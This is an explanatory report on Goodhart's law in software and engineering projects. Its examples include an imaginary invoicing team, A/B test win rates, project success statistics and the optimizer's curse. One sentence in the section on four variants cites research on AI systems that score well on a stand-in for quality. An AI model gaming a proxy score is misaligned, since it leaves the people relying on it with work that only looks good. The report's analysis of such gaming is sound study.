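# Goodhart's law in engineering projects: when shipping dates and feature counts stand in for product value

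## Goodhart's law and why projects are steered by stand-ins

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people steer by it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England in the 1970s. Engineering projects supply many examples because managers can seldom observe a project's goal while the work is under way. That goal is usually product value, the benefit a product brings to its users and owner over its life, net of what it costs them. Managers instead use a proxy, something observable that stands in for the goal. In software, the proxy is often a release date or the number of finished features. A measure that people only watch becomes a target when decisions or rewards depend on reaching a certain value of it.

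This report uses an imaginary team as its example throughout. The team makes invoicing software for small firms, which buy it so that their own customers will pay them sooner. Its employer judges it by whether it releases ten features by 30 June. Earlier payment is the goal, and releasing ten features by 30 June is the proxy. The proxy is also a target, because next year's budget depends on it. The arrangement is ordinary, and the people who set it up may have had good reasons for it. It fails if the team releases its ten features and the small firms still wait as long as before for their money.

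### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. Many adopted targets for the amount of money in the economy, because money looked easier to manage and had so far moved closely with incomes and prices. Goodhart recalls this in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a history reposted online, where he calls money an "intermediate, and potentially manageable, variable".

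The British version of the policy rested on a 1970 estimate by Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England, who found a fairly stable relation between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. If the relation held, the Bank could keep money growth in check through interest rates alone, without direct limits on bank lending, and it dropped those limits in 1971. According to Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), banks then began to compete hard for deposits, offering large depositors such good rates that some borrowers could arguably make a profit by depositing what they had borrowed. Those deposits formed part of broad money, the total that the Bank had chosen as its main indicator. Broad money shot up in 1972 and 1973, far out of line with incomes and interest rates, and the relation broke down within a couple of years of the estimate. Narrow money, which the Bank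 had not chosen, behaved much as before. Goodhart noticed that in other countries, too, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen.

In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies the paper in a bibliography as the first to refer to the law. Goodhart has since called the sentence a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

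Goodhart's original example is also less clear-cut than its fame suggests. Critics blamed the surge in money on lax policy, and the rise and fall of broad money still came before a rise and fall in inflation. A central bank that watched broad money might have had a useful warning, even though the formula it meant to use to guide policy had failed.

*Goodhart's law* also points out that people under a target change their behaviour, and the authorities who set it may do so too. Once they have announced a target, they want to claim success, so they may ignore suspicions that someone is manipulating the result. A manager who has promised the board ten features is in much the same position.

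The best-known wording of the law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," she wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the audit of British universities. She was adapting a similar sentence that Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability, had published a year earlier. Her example was examination results, as *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's open-science glossary, notes. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that result distinguishes one student from another.

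Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of government programmes, reached a similar idea independently. His best-known statement of it, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), is that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The reprint, Campbell (2011), illustrates both effects with police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves. Under pressure to raise the rate, officers made the number unreliable by leaving complaints unrecorded unless they had solved them. The pressure also damaged justice itself, because burglars could earn lighter sentences by confessing to old unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who had studied the practice, believed that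 many of those confessions were false. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

Campbell has a good claim to priority. He presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference, although it did not appear in print until December 1976. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms As Experiments*, had already warned that people would tend to make indicators the goal of social action, instead of the problems those indicators imperfectly reflect. That passage seems to establish his priority for the idea, though not for the famous wording. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits both men with noting the problem independently, Campbell first.

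The differences are easier to see with the invoicing team. Suppose that in past years the releases with more features were also the ones after which firms received their money sooner. Goodhart's sentence is about that pattern, and the prediction is that it will fade once the company relies on it. Strathern's is about information: a manager who reads "ten out of ten" in July no longer learns much about the software. Campbell's law adds harm to the work, for instance when developers stop testing payment reminders so as to finish a tenth feature that nobody wanted. (Economists call this drift of effort away from unmeasured tasks the multitask problem.)

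Strathern's wording is also the most absolute. Goodhart described only a tendency in 1975, though he later quoted himself in his memoir without the words "tend to". The blogger alexwlchan, in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, cites a remark by Cat Hicks, a psychologist who studies software teams, that people in technology who cite Goodhart's law mostly mean Campbell's. This is probably right for complaints about deadlines, because someone who blames a bad product on its release date is complaining about the product, and only secondarily about the date as a source of information.

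### Why projects use proxies at all

Manheim and Garrabrant explain in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that decision-makers act on a proxy because they know too little to act on the goal itself. For product value, these gaps in knowledge have fairly specific causes.

One of them is delay. A small firm needs months of invoices to tell whether its customers pay sooner, and the company needs years to find out whether the software earned more than it cost. By then the team is working on something else. Companies that run experiments on live websites have the same problem over shorter periods. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for such experiments, scores how reliably a faster metric can substitute for a slow outcome. One of its cautionary examples is that a site can get more clicks with misleading headlines while its readers grow less satisfied.

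Product value is hard to measure even if a company waits for the results. Payment times vary with the season, the size of the invoice and the health of the customer's business. It is also hard to tell what caused an improvement. If small firms receive their money four days sooner in the autumn, the cause may be the developers' work, the support staff who trained the firms, a bank that introduced faster transfers, or a recovering economy. A company that wanted to pay bonuses for those four days would first have to work out how much each contributed.

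On 30 June, anyone can check whether the release is out and count its features. Sales staff can plan a launch around the date. If an outside supplier does the work, client and supplier can write the date and the feature list into a contract, and a court can decide whether the supplier delivered. But for a clause about earlier payment, they would need to agree on a baseline, a method of measurement and who bears the risk of a recession.

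People may choose a number they can check even when they know it is incomplete. Campbell describes how the American military in Vietnam replaced unbelievably large, unverifiable estimates of enemy casualties with a count of bodies left on the battlefield, accepting that the count might be too low. This was arguably a better measure, but commanders also began to rate battalions by it, and soldiers began to aim for bodies to count, alongside or instead of older aims such as holding territory. Campbell links the massacre at My Lai to this pressure. Confusing the count with the purpose is an extreme case of what researchers now call surrogation, in which people come to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. The harm Campbell describes followed from the decision to judge units by the count, which was separate from the decision to count bodies.

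### From effort to value

Between the work of a team and the benefit to users lie several steps:

effort → output → milestone → use → product value

Output is what a team produces, such as a feature. A milestone is a dated event in the project plan, such as a release or a customer's formal acceptance, that someone declares met or missed. An outcome is what changes for users because of the output, and it is at the right-hand end of the chain. In the example, the ten features are output, and a shorter wait between sending an invoice and receiving the money is an outcome. Product value also depends on what the small firms pay for the software, the time they spend learning it, and the company's own costs.

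Any link can fail while the others hold. The developers may work hard all spring on the tax calculations without finishing a feature. They may finish all ten features but miss the milestone because an app store takes two weeks to approve the release. The release may come out on time, but the small firms may keep using their spreadsheets. Or the firms may use the new reminders every day and be paid no sooner, because the large companies they supply pay every invoice after sixty days.

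A product may also succeed even if the team misses its milestone, for example when the one feature that speeds up payment doesn't come out until August.

An example in Campbell, taken from the sociologist Peter Blau's work on government offices, suggests that moving a target further along the chain helps less than a company might hope. An employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which is an output, and they responded with quick interviews that did little for the jobseekers. Rating staff by the number of people placed in jobs is much closer to measuring an outcome, but they then concentrated on those who were easiest to place and neglected the people who most needed the service. The invoicing company could have the same problem if it rewarded the team for shorter payment times, since the team could recruit small firms whose customers already pay promptly.

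Campbell's 1969 paper is a useful model for checking the links one at a time. After an alarming number of road deaths in 1955, the governor of Connecticut ordered a crackdown on speeding. Campbell first checked whether the crackdown had happened, and found an abrupt jump in licence suspensions for speeding. He then asked whether drivers had slowed down. Nobody had measured their speed, so he used a drop in speeding offences as a share of all traffic offences, and treated it only as a possible sign. Finally, he compared road deaths with those in four similar states. He concluded that the crackdown had had some effect, beyond the fall expected anyway after an unusually bad year. He also found that, judging by arrests, more of the drivers with suspended licences were driving regardless, a side effect of the crackdown.

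A manager of the invoicing project could do much the same by finding out how many small firms have switched on the reminders, then how long those firms wait for payment, and then how long firms without the new release wait.

### Four variants

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in December 2017 that there are at least four mechanisms by which a proxy and a goal diverge when someone optimises for the proxy. He and David Manheim developed the scheme in their 2018 paper, and researchers still use it. For example, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws on it to discuss AI systems that score well on a stand-in for quality.

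| Variant | How proxy and goal come apart | In the invoicing project |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors, so the goal falls short of the score. | The company picks the ten features with the highest forecasts of days saved, and after release they save fewer days than forecast. |
| Causal | The proxy went along with the goal without causing it, so raising the proxy does not raise the goal. | Long visits to customers used to lead both to more features and to faster payment; the team now adds features without the visits, and payment is no faster. |
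| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range and stops doing so when someone pushes it beyond that range. | Going from two features per release to four helped users, but ten at once crowd the screen so badly that they cannot find the reminder button. |
| Adversarial | People with aims of their own change the proxy, or what they report of it, to suit those aims. | The team splits one reminder feature into three and counts each of them. |

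Splitting the reminder feature is a case of gaming, which means raising a measure in ways that do not serve the goal. The other three rows do not require gaming or bad faith. The regressional variant is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, so even an honest company with careful forecasts will encounter it. The extremal variant depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard people select or act to raise the proxy.

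The variants are not sharply separated, and several often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant also extend the causal variant to cases where the intervention itself changes the relation. In their example, a planner uses a good model of wind speed to site windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind. They concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. Goodhart's own case is probably closest to the adversarial variant, since the banks did not object to the Bank of England's aims and were pursuing market share.

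The variant matters because a fix for one may not work on another. A company can allow for luck by lowering its forecasts, but this won't stop a team from splitting features into smaller ones to raise its count. Even a team that would never do this will crowd the screen with features if the target is high enough.

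## How well does shipping predict product value?

A proxy can be a poor guide to its goal even before anyone tries to raise the proxy. Suppose the invoicing company set no target, and the team released the ten features it believed would help. Companies that run large websites can tell better than most how many such features actually help, because they can test one feature at a time.

### Feature tests

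The usual method is a randomised experiment called an A/B test. Software randomly assigns each user to either the current version of a product or a version with one change, and the company compares the two groups on a metric it chose beforehand. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the change. The invoicing company could switch on payment reminders for a random half of its customers and compare how long each half waits to be paid.

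A before-and-after comparison is easier but can mislead badly. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from a property website. When two versions were compared in the same week, the new one's click-through rate was about 2 percentage points higher. Comparing the new version's second week with the old version's first week would have shown a gain of 11 points, mostly from other differences between the weeks.

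Kohavi's team ran a platform on which Microsoft tested changes to its websites. About a third of the ideas improved the metric their designers wanted to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third made the metric worse. All of them had passed the company's internal reviews, and developers had built them.

The one-third figures are rough estimates. The platform had run 54 experiments in three financial years, although Microsoft's search engine ran many more separately. Teams may also test the ideas they doubt and release the others untested, which would make the average released feature better than the average tested one. Kohavi and colleagues think this bias is smaller than most people assume, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still succeeded less than half the time.

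They also consider a team that launches ten ideas without measuring them. Roughly three help, three do nothing and three do harm, so the ten together add fairly little value. If the invoicing team tested its ten features and kept only the three or four that worked, it would have a lower feature count but a better product.

Without a test, people may not notice the harm. When Microsoft's Office website replaced a yes/no rating with five stars, it lost more than 80% of its responses. Even then, the company took eight months to detect the problem, analyse it and replace the new version. Without a test, a feature that lowers a metric by only 3% would almost certainly stay. Kohavi and colleagues remark that it is easier to declare success when a feature launches than to make success depend on whether customers like it.

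Experienced people are also poor at predicting which changes will work. Kohavi's team offered a shirt to anyone who could guess the results of six out of eight past tests, with three possible answers for each. More than 200 people entered and nobody won. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, while blind guessing would give about 2.7. The organisers wanted to make a point and may have picked surprising tests, so the quiz probably makes people's judgement look worse than it is.

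Success rates at other companies are mostly below a third. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected several in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* and warned that companies may count successes differently. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (September 2025) reports a rate of about 12% for the two divisions that run about 80% of the company's tests, and Rydberg (2026) repeats the 12% figure in *What experiments actually teach you*. The research papers *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) and *Squoosh Bench* (2026) supply further counts, from 600 company experiments and 318 past website tests respectively.

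| Where the tests ran | Share that succeeded | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2009 | about 33% | Rough estimate across many websites |
| Bing | 15% | Search engine that Microsoft had already tuned heavily |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | Companies may count successes differently |
| Airbnb search | 8% | One part of the product |
| Spotify, 2025 and 2026 | about 12% | Includes changes that nobody expected to improve anything |
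| 600 company experiments, 2025 | at most 15% | 90 had a significant effect, and some of those may have been harmful |
| *Squoosh Bench*, 2026 | 43% | Selected sample; 36% favoured the original and 21% were inconclusive |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake. Spotify counts a win only if at least one success metric improves and no metric gets worse, it counts a restarted test as a new one, and many of its tests are safety checks on new infrastructure. All of this lowers Spotify's win rate. Its engineers add that improvements are harder to find in a product already optimised for years, so a young invoicing product might do better.

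Some recorded wins are also due to chance. If 100 out of 1,000 ideas really help, which is the rate at Booking.com, a test that catches 80% of real improvements will find 80 of them. At the usual threshold, 2.5% of the 900 useless ideas will also look like improvements by chance, which adds 22 or 23 false wins. By this calculation, which Kohavi and colleagues set out in 2022, about 22% of the "winning" features do nothing. The real winners also tend to look better than they are.

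These rates are only indirect evidence about product value, because the metric in a test is itself a proxy, often clicks or sales over a few weeks. They still suggest that release alone is weak evidence of improvement, and that releasing often does not prevent the product from getting worse. Spotify describes a team whose delivery figures look healthy while small losses accumulate, such as 0.2% on a metric that nobody watches. Twenty such losses on the same metric would lower it by about 4%.

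Many companies have too few users to run these tests. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer recommend at least thousands of active users, and preferably tens of thousands. An invoicing company with 300 customers has to judge its features some other way.

### Features that nobody uses

One alternative is to check whether people use what the team has released. According to a popular statistic, users rarely or never use 64% of features. Jim Johnson, chairman of the Standish Group, a firm that collects figures on IT projects, presented it at a software conference in Sardinia in 2002. Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, reported in *The XP 2002 Conference* (2002) that, according to Johnson, people never used 45% of features and used only 20% often or always.

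Others have since applied the number to software in general. In Mountain Goat Software's *Are 64% of Features Really Rarely or Never Used?*, the trainer Mike Cohn says he asked the Standish Group where it came from. The firm had studied four internal-use applications at four companies, too few to support an estimate for the whole industry.

Pendo, which sells software for tracking product use, later calculated a still higher figure from its own anonymised data, with 80% of features in the average product rarely or never used. This is better evidence that use is concentrated in a few features, though Pendo has a commercial interest in the finding.

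Low use also doesn't necessarily mean low value. According to an article on Microsoft's developer site, users may not know a feature exists, may find it too difficult, or may need it only in limited circumstances. A small firm may export its accounts for the tax office only once a year and still refuse to buy invoicing software that can't export them.

### Whole projects: the CHAOS reports

The Standish Group is better known for its CHAOS reports on whole projects. At the same conference, Johnson said that 28% of IT projects succeeded, 49% were "challenged" and 23% failed. Standish counted a project as a success if it finished on time, on budget and with most of the expected features, whether or not anyone benefited from it.

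Fowler objected that a late, over-budget project is a failure of the estimate. His example was Windows 95, which he called a big success for Microsoft despite its delays. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) extended the objection in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, arguing that the Chaos Report's definitions measure only how well people forecast cost, time and functionality.

Suppose two teams each take nine months to build the same invoicing software. One had promised it in six months and the other in twelve. Under the CHAOS definition, the first project is challenged and the second is a success, although the customers got the same product after the same wait. A company that manages by this success rate can raise it by promising less, which is why Eveleens and Verhoef say that managing this way perverts good estimation practice. They also call the published averages meaningless,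 because Standish combined forecasts whose biases it did not know. When they applied the definitions to their own 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 projects, the results did not reflect what had happened in them.

Accurate forecasts have some value. If the sales staff have booked a launch event for July, an October release loses the company money and perhaps customers. But the objection still applies when someone reads the 28% as the share of IT projects that were worth doing.

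### Whole projects: Flyvbjerg's figures

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on large projects, also counts benefits, which the CHAOS definition omits. He and the journalist Dan Gardner report, in a Next Big Idea Club summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% do both and deliver the expected benefits.

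According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, Flyvbjerg's database contains more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910 (Dan Gardner has put the number of countries above 160). The fields include IT, Olympic Games, roads and dams. The Wall Street Journal's *'How Big Things Get Done' Review* (2023) notes that the database includes both public and private projects. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner gives passengers moved and conference attendance as examples of benefits.

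Dividing 0.5 by 8.5 shows that about one in 17 of the projects that met budget and schedule also delivered the promised benefits. To know whether meeting budget and schedule predicts value, we would need the same share for projects that ran late or over budget. If only one in 50 of those delivered their benefits, meeting budget and schedule would be a useful sign of value, even though one in 17 is a low share.

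An earlier estimate by Flyvbjerg has a related problem. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he put the share of very large projects that met each of the three promises at about one in ten, and multiplied the three shares to get one success in a thousand. Multiplying them treats the promises as independent, so it assumes an answer to the question here, namely that projects delivered on time are no more likely than late ones to produce their benefits.

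Data on benefits are also scarce. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) used an earlier sample of 2,062 public projects, mostly in transport and energy, from 104 countries. Only 327 had figures for both cost and benefits. If the larger database has similar gaps, the 0.5% is based on far fewer than 16,000 projects. The sample may also make the average project look better than it is, because badly run projects often do not release their data.

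For this sample, the researchers compared benefits in the first year of operation with those forecast when the decision to build was made. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) report in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* that projects that fall short in the first year tend to fall short later as well, which makes using a single year less of a limitation.

The bigger difficulty is that the 0.5% figure also measures forecasting accuracy. A railway that carries 95% of its predicted passengers has missed its target but may still be well worth having. In the 2021 study, benefits averaged 94% of the forecast. Roads, bridges, buildings and power plants came close to their forecasts, while rail projects averaged only 66%. Costs were further off, with average overruns of 24% for roads, 40% for rail and 85% for dams. Only 0.5% of big projects met all three targets, but the share that were worth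 building could be much higher.

### Sydney Opera House and Iridium

The Sydney Opera House shows how far delivery and value can diverge. When the government of New South Wales chose the design in 1957, it expected to pay the equivalent of about 7 million Australian dollars. The building opened in 1973, ten years late, and cost 102 million. Because it was late and over budget, it does not count as a success under the CHAOS definition. Yet it is now the best-known building in Australia, and UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 2007. The value of that fame is hard to estimate in dollars, though, and musicians complained about the concert hall's acoustics for decades.

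Flyvbjerg and Bester report that the Great Belt bridge in Denmark cost 45% more and produced 90% more benefits than planned, which made it profitable.

Iridium had the opposite experience. The satellite telephone company, which grew out of the electronics firm Motorola, put a network of 66 satellites into orbit for about 5 billion US dollars. It began service in November 1998, only weeks later than planned. In August 1999 it filed for bankruptcy with about 20,000 subscribers, far too few to pay its debts. While its engineers were building the network, ordinary mobile coverage had spread to most places business travellers went, and ordinary mobile phones were smaller and cheaper and worked indoors. Investors could tell from each successful launch that the engineering was on course, but not whether enough people would subscribe.

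New owners bought the network for a tiny fraction of its cost, and it still serves ships, aircraft and armed forces. The network therefore proved useful in the end, although its first investors lost nearly everything.

### DeMarco's argument about control

Projects such as the Opera House may seem to show that budgets matter little if the product is good enough. Tom DeMarco, a consultant whose 1982 book had taught many software managers to measure their work, argued something close to this in 2009. He imagined two projects that would each cost about a million dollars, one producing $1.1 million in value and the other more than $50 million. He wrote that strict control is important for the first but hardly matters for the second, so a company that concentrates on control is probably working on something of minor value.

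The arithmetic partly supports DeMarco. A 20% overrun turns the first project into a loss of 100,000 dollars, while the second still earns almost 49 million and would be an excellent investment even if its cost doubled. His example shows that an overrun is less likely to make a valuable project a mistake. But the overrun is 200,000 dollars in both cases, and the owner would be glad to save that money in either.

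The argument also depends on knowing in advance which project will be valuable. Feature tests give reason to doubt this, since most of the ideas that failed at Microsoft had looked valuable to the people who built them. A manager who relaxes control over a project thought to be worth 50 million dollars may find out later that it is worth far less.

DeMarco's real examples were Google Earth and Wikipedia, which he presented as wonderful products of projects without much control. Jack Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, disagreed with most of the article and wondered how much DeMarco could know about development at so secretive a company as Google. The examples also have a selection problem, because testing whether loose control is harmless would require including the loosely controlled projects that nobody remembers. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein make a similar criticism of the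 economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1967, from eleven projects, that planners who underestimate difficulties are typically rescued by creativity that they also underestimated.

Flyvbjerg and Bester come closest to doing this. In about 80% of cases, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs. The gains in the other 20% were too small to offset those losses, unlike in start-up investing, where a few successes might make up for many failures. This is evidence against relying on occasional big successes to make up for loose budgets, at least in public works. Software may be different, because a program can often serve fifty times its expected users at little extra cost, while a bridge cannot carry fifty times its expected traffic. The study also compares costs and benefits with their forecasts, whereas DeMarco was writing about the size of the benefits relative to the costs.

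A valuable project may need tighter control over time than over money. If the 50-million-dollar product will earn ten million dollars a year until a rival replaces it in five years, a one-year delay could cost ten million. The same delay on the smaller project would cost about 220,000 dollars.

DeMarco wanted managers to keep some control of time and money. He suggested they keep the finish date to themselves and have the team add the most valuable pieces first, ready to deliver whatever it has at a week's notice. For the invoicing team, that would mean finishing the reminders before the tenth feature. The plan still requires someone to rank the features correctly, and the people who entered Microsoft's quiz could not even tell which changes had helped.

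## Picking projects by their estimated value

To add the most valuable pieces first, as DeMarco advised, a team has to estimate what each piece is worth. If it then builds the pieces with the highest estimates, it will usually get less value than it expected, even if the estimates are honest and right on average. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

### How much of a high score is real

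Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus random noise. For a list of candidate features, this becomes:

score = value + error

A feature with a high score may be valuable, or someone may have overestimated it. Usually both are partly true, so the best guess of its value lies between its score and the average. Where it lies depends on the variances of value and error. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and both measure how widely numbers spread around their average.)

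The best straight-line prediction of value from score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two, which measures how far they move together, divided by the variance of the score. If the errors have nothing to do with the values, that covariance is simply the variance of value, and the variance of the score is the sum of the other two variances. Statisticians call the resulting slope the shrinkage factor:

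shrinkage factor = var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

With a factor of one half, a feature that scores 20 above average should be worth about 10 above average. The formula assumes that the errors average zero, are unrelated to value and are about the same size for every feature. If value and error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the prediction is right on average at every score. For other distributions, it is an approximation and can be badly wrong for extreme scores.

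Suppose the invoicing team forecasts what each of twenty candidate features would earn, in thousands of dollars a year. The true values and the forecast errors each have a standard deviation of 10, so the shrinkage factor is 100 / (100 + 100), or one half. The forecasts have a standard deviation of √200, about 14.1. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest forecast should therefore be about 26 above average, and the true value of that feature about 13 above average.

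A feature picked at random would be worth 0 above average, so the forecasts gain the company about 13,000 dollars a year even though they exaggerate the winner's advantage twofold. Perfect forecasts would gain it about 19,000. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Candidates | Standard deviation of errors | Winner's score above average | Winner's value above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 21 | 17 |
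| 20 | 10 | 26 | 13 |
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 8 |
| 200 | 10 | 39 | 19 |

The highest score, 42, belongs to the least valuable winner because it comes from the least accurate forecasts. Adding candidates raises the winner's value, but it increases the shortfall from the estimate just as much.

### The optimizer's curse

In the study of business decisions, this disappointment takes its name from Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so a decision-maker who picks that option overestimates its value by an average of 0.85.

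The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is then chosen more often on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made the disappointment look too small in the original paper. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

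The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that a decision may be perfectly good even when the forecast of its result is too optimistic. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two with a measure called regret, the value lost by not picking the option that was truly best. In the twenty-feature example, the winner falls 13 short of its score, but the regret is only between 5 and 6. Halving every score would remove the shortfall but not change the regret, because the features would stay in the same order. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, uncorrected scores were the best guide for choosing an option whenever the options differed at all.

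### Winning feature tests

A/B test results are also scores with errors, and companies mostly launch the features whose results pass a threshold. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner’s Curse and the Need to Shrink*, explain that looking only at statistically significant results leads people to overestimate effects, especially when a test has little chance of detecting a real effect (low power).

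Suppose payment reminders actually bring payment forward by one day, and the test's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is also one day. A measured gain then counts as significant only if it reaches nearly two days, so every win is at least about twice the true effect, and the average win is 2.5 days. If the test were precise enough to detect the effect 80% of the time, the average win would overstate it by only about an eighth.

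Nobody knows the true effects of real features, but a company can check a result against new data. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, randomly split the users in each of 1,026 tests by one product team into two halves. They selected the 168 tests whose first half showed a fairly clear effect, then checked those results against the second half, which they had not used in the selection. Estimates from the first halves were too high, more so in tests with under twenty million users, though the largest effects needed hardly any correction.

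In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler added up the measured gains from features that met Amazon's launch criteria in 2023. The total fell by nearly 60% after he shrank each estimate. One product group's share of the total fell by about half and another's rose by about 40%, which would matter to a company that allocates budgets by claimed gains. These figures depend on Kessler's statistical model, since he did not repeat the tests.

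*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) compares the first and second results of 167 tests that Meta ran again on new samples. Shrinking the first results by a common rule brought them about 12% closer to the second results, on average. A method that shrinks very large effects less brought them 21% closer. The second results also contain chance errors, so even perfect estimates would not have matched them exactly.

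### The lowest bid and the earliest date

A client who picks the supplier with the earliest promised date has the same problem. Suppose five suppliers would each need nine months to build the invoicing software, and their honest estimates have errors with a standard deviation of two months. On average, the earliest of the five dates will be 2.3 months too early, so the client is promised delivery in under seven months and gets it in nine. Choosing the earliest date doesn't get the client the software any sooner, because all five suppliers are equally fast.

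The evidence from software concerns effort and price, which are closely related to dates. Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, combined a statistical model with an experiment in which professionals estimated and then completed a set of tasks. He found that selection bias could explain much of the effort overruns. Evidence from real projects was consistent with this but had other possible explanations. Few of the software providers he asked were aware of the effect.

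The same argument has become part of a dispute about honesty in public works. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove in *Optimism bias in project appraisal* that even if forecasts are right on average across all proposals, they will be too optimistic for the proposals that a government picks because of those forecasts. Systematic overruns can therefore occur even when nobody misrepresents a project. Flyvbjerg has argued that they must come from promoters who do, because honest errors would scatter evenly around zero.

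To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 Swedish road and rail proposals, treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefit to cost. The forecasts for the chosen projects were too optimistic by roughly 15% with errors of about 30%, and by about 30% with errors of 50%, for both costs and benefits. These biases are similar in size to many real overruns. They acknowledge that promoters may still be lying, but argue that an average overrun cannot prove it.

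They also show that a stricter cut-off makes the bias larger, so a government that raises the bar because past projects disappointed it will increase the bias. But the chosen projects were still much better than projects picked at random, even when the forecasts were very noisy, so large forecasting errors are a poor reason to stop comparing costs and benefits.

### Shrinking the estimates

The usual correction is to move each score towards the average by the shrinkage factor. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this type, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the twenty-feature example, the company would plan for the winning feature to deliver 13 above average instead of 26.

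The correction can also change which feature looks best if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose feature A scores 30 above average on a guess with an error of 20, and feature B scores 15 above average on a careful study with an error of 5. Their shrinkage factors are 0.2 and 0.8, so A is probably worth about 6 above average and B about 12.

To do this, the company needs to know the average value of its features, how widely their true values vary and how large the errors are. A company with many past tests can estimate the variation in true values by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the scores. It also has to assume that the next feature resembles the old ones, which Deng and colleagues report that people who run tests sometimes doubt. The invoicing company has only a few past releases, so it would have to guess. A rough guess may be good enough,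 because in Kessler's simulations shrinking reduced the bias unless true effects varied more than twice as widely as the company had assumed.

Discounting every estimate by the same factor works poorly when a few features are far better than the rest, because it discounts real breakthroughs as heavily as lucky errors. Mudd and colleagues therefore reduce the discount for very large effects. They also warn that their correction is not enough if a team tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the tests that passed.

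### When harder selection stops helping

With normal distributions and unrelated errors, choosing from more candidates always raises the winner's expected value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the result can differ for other distributions, depending on their tails, or how quickly extreme values become rare. Adult height has a light tail because nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail because some people own thousands of times the average.

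Heavy-tailed errors are dangerous because one very large error can outweigh every real difference in value. Suppose one forecast in a hundred contains a typing error that adds a random amount, often millions of dollars. With ten features, there is about a 90% chance that no forecast contains a typing error, and picking the top score works well. With a thousand features, about ten forecasts contain one, and the feature with the largest typing error almost certainly gets the top score. These errors are unrelated to value, so the company is in effect picking a feature at random.

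El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove something close to this for goals that have an upper limit. If the errors follow a power law, which is a heavy-tailed distribution, harder selection first raises the expected value and then lowers it to the average of an unselected option, but no further. If the errors are exponential, with a lighter tail than a power law's, the expected value levels off. If value and error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail, and the score remains an excellent guide for the highest-scoring options when value does.

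El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between score and value is 0.9, choosing fewer than the top 49% may backfire, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits make sense only for some heavy-tailed errors. In the twenty-feature example, the correlation is 0.71, so by the same formula any selection could backfire, yet picking the top feature gains $13,000 a year.

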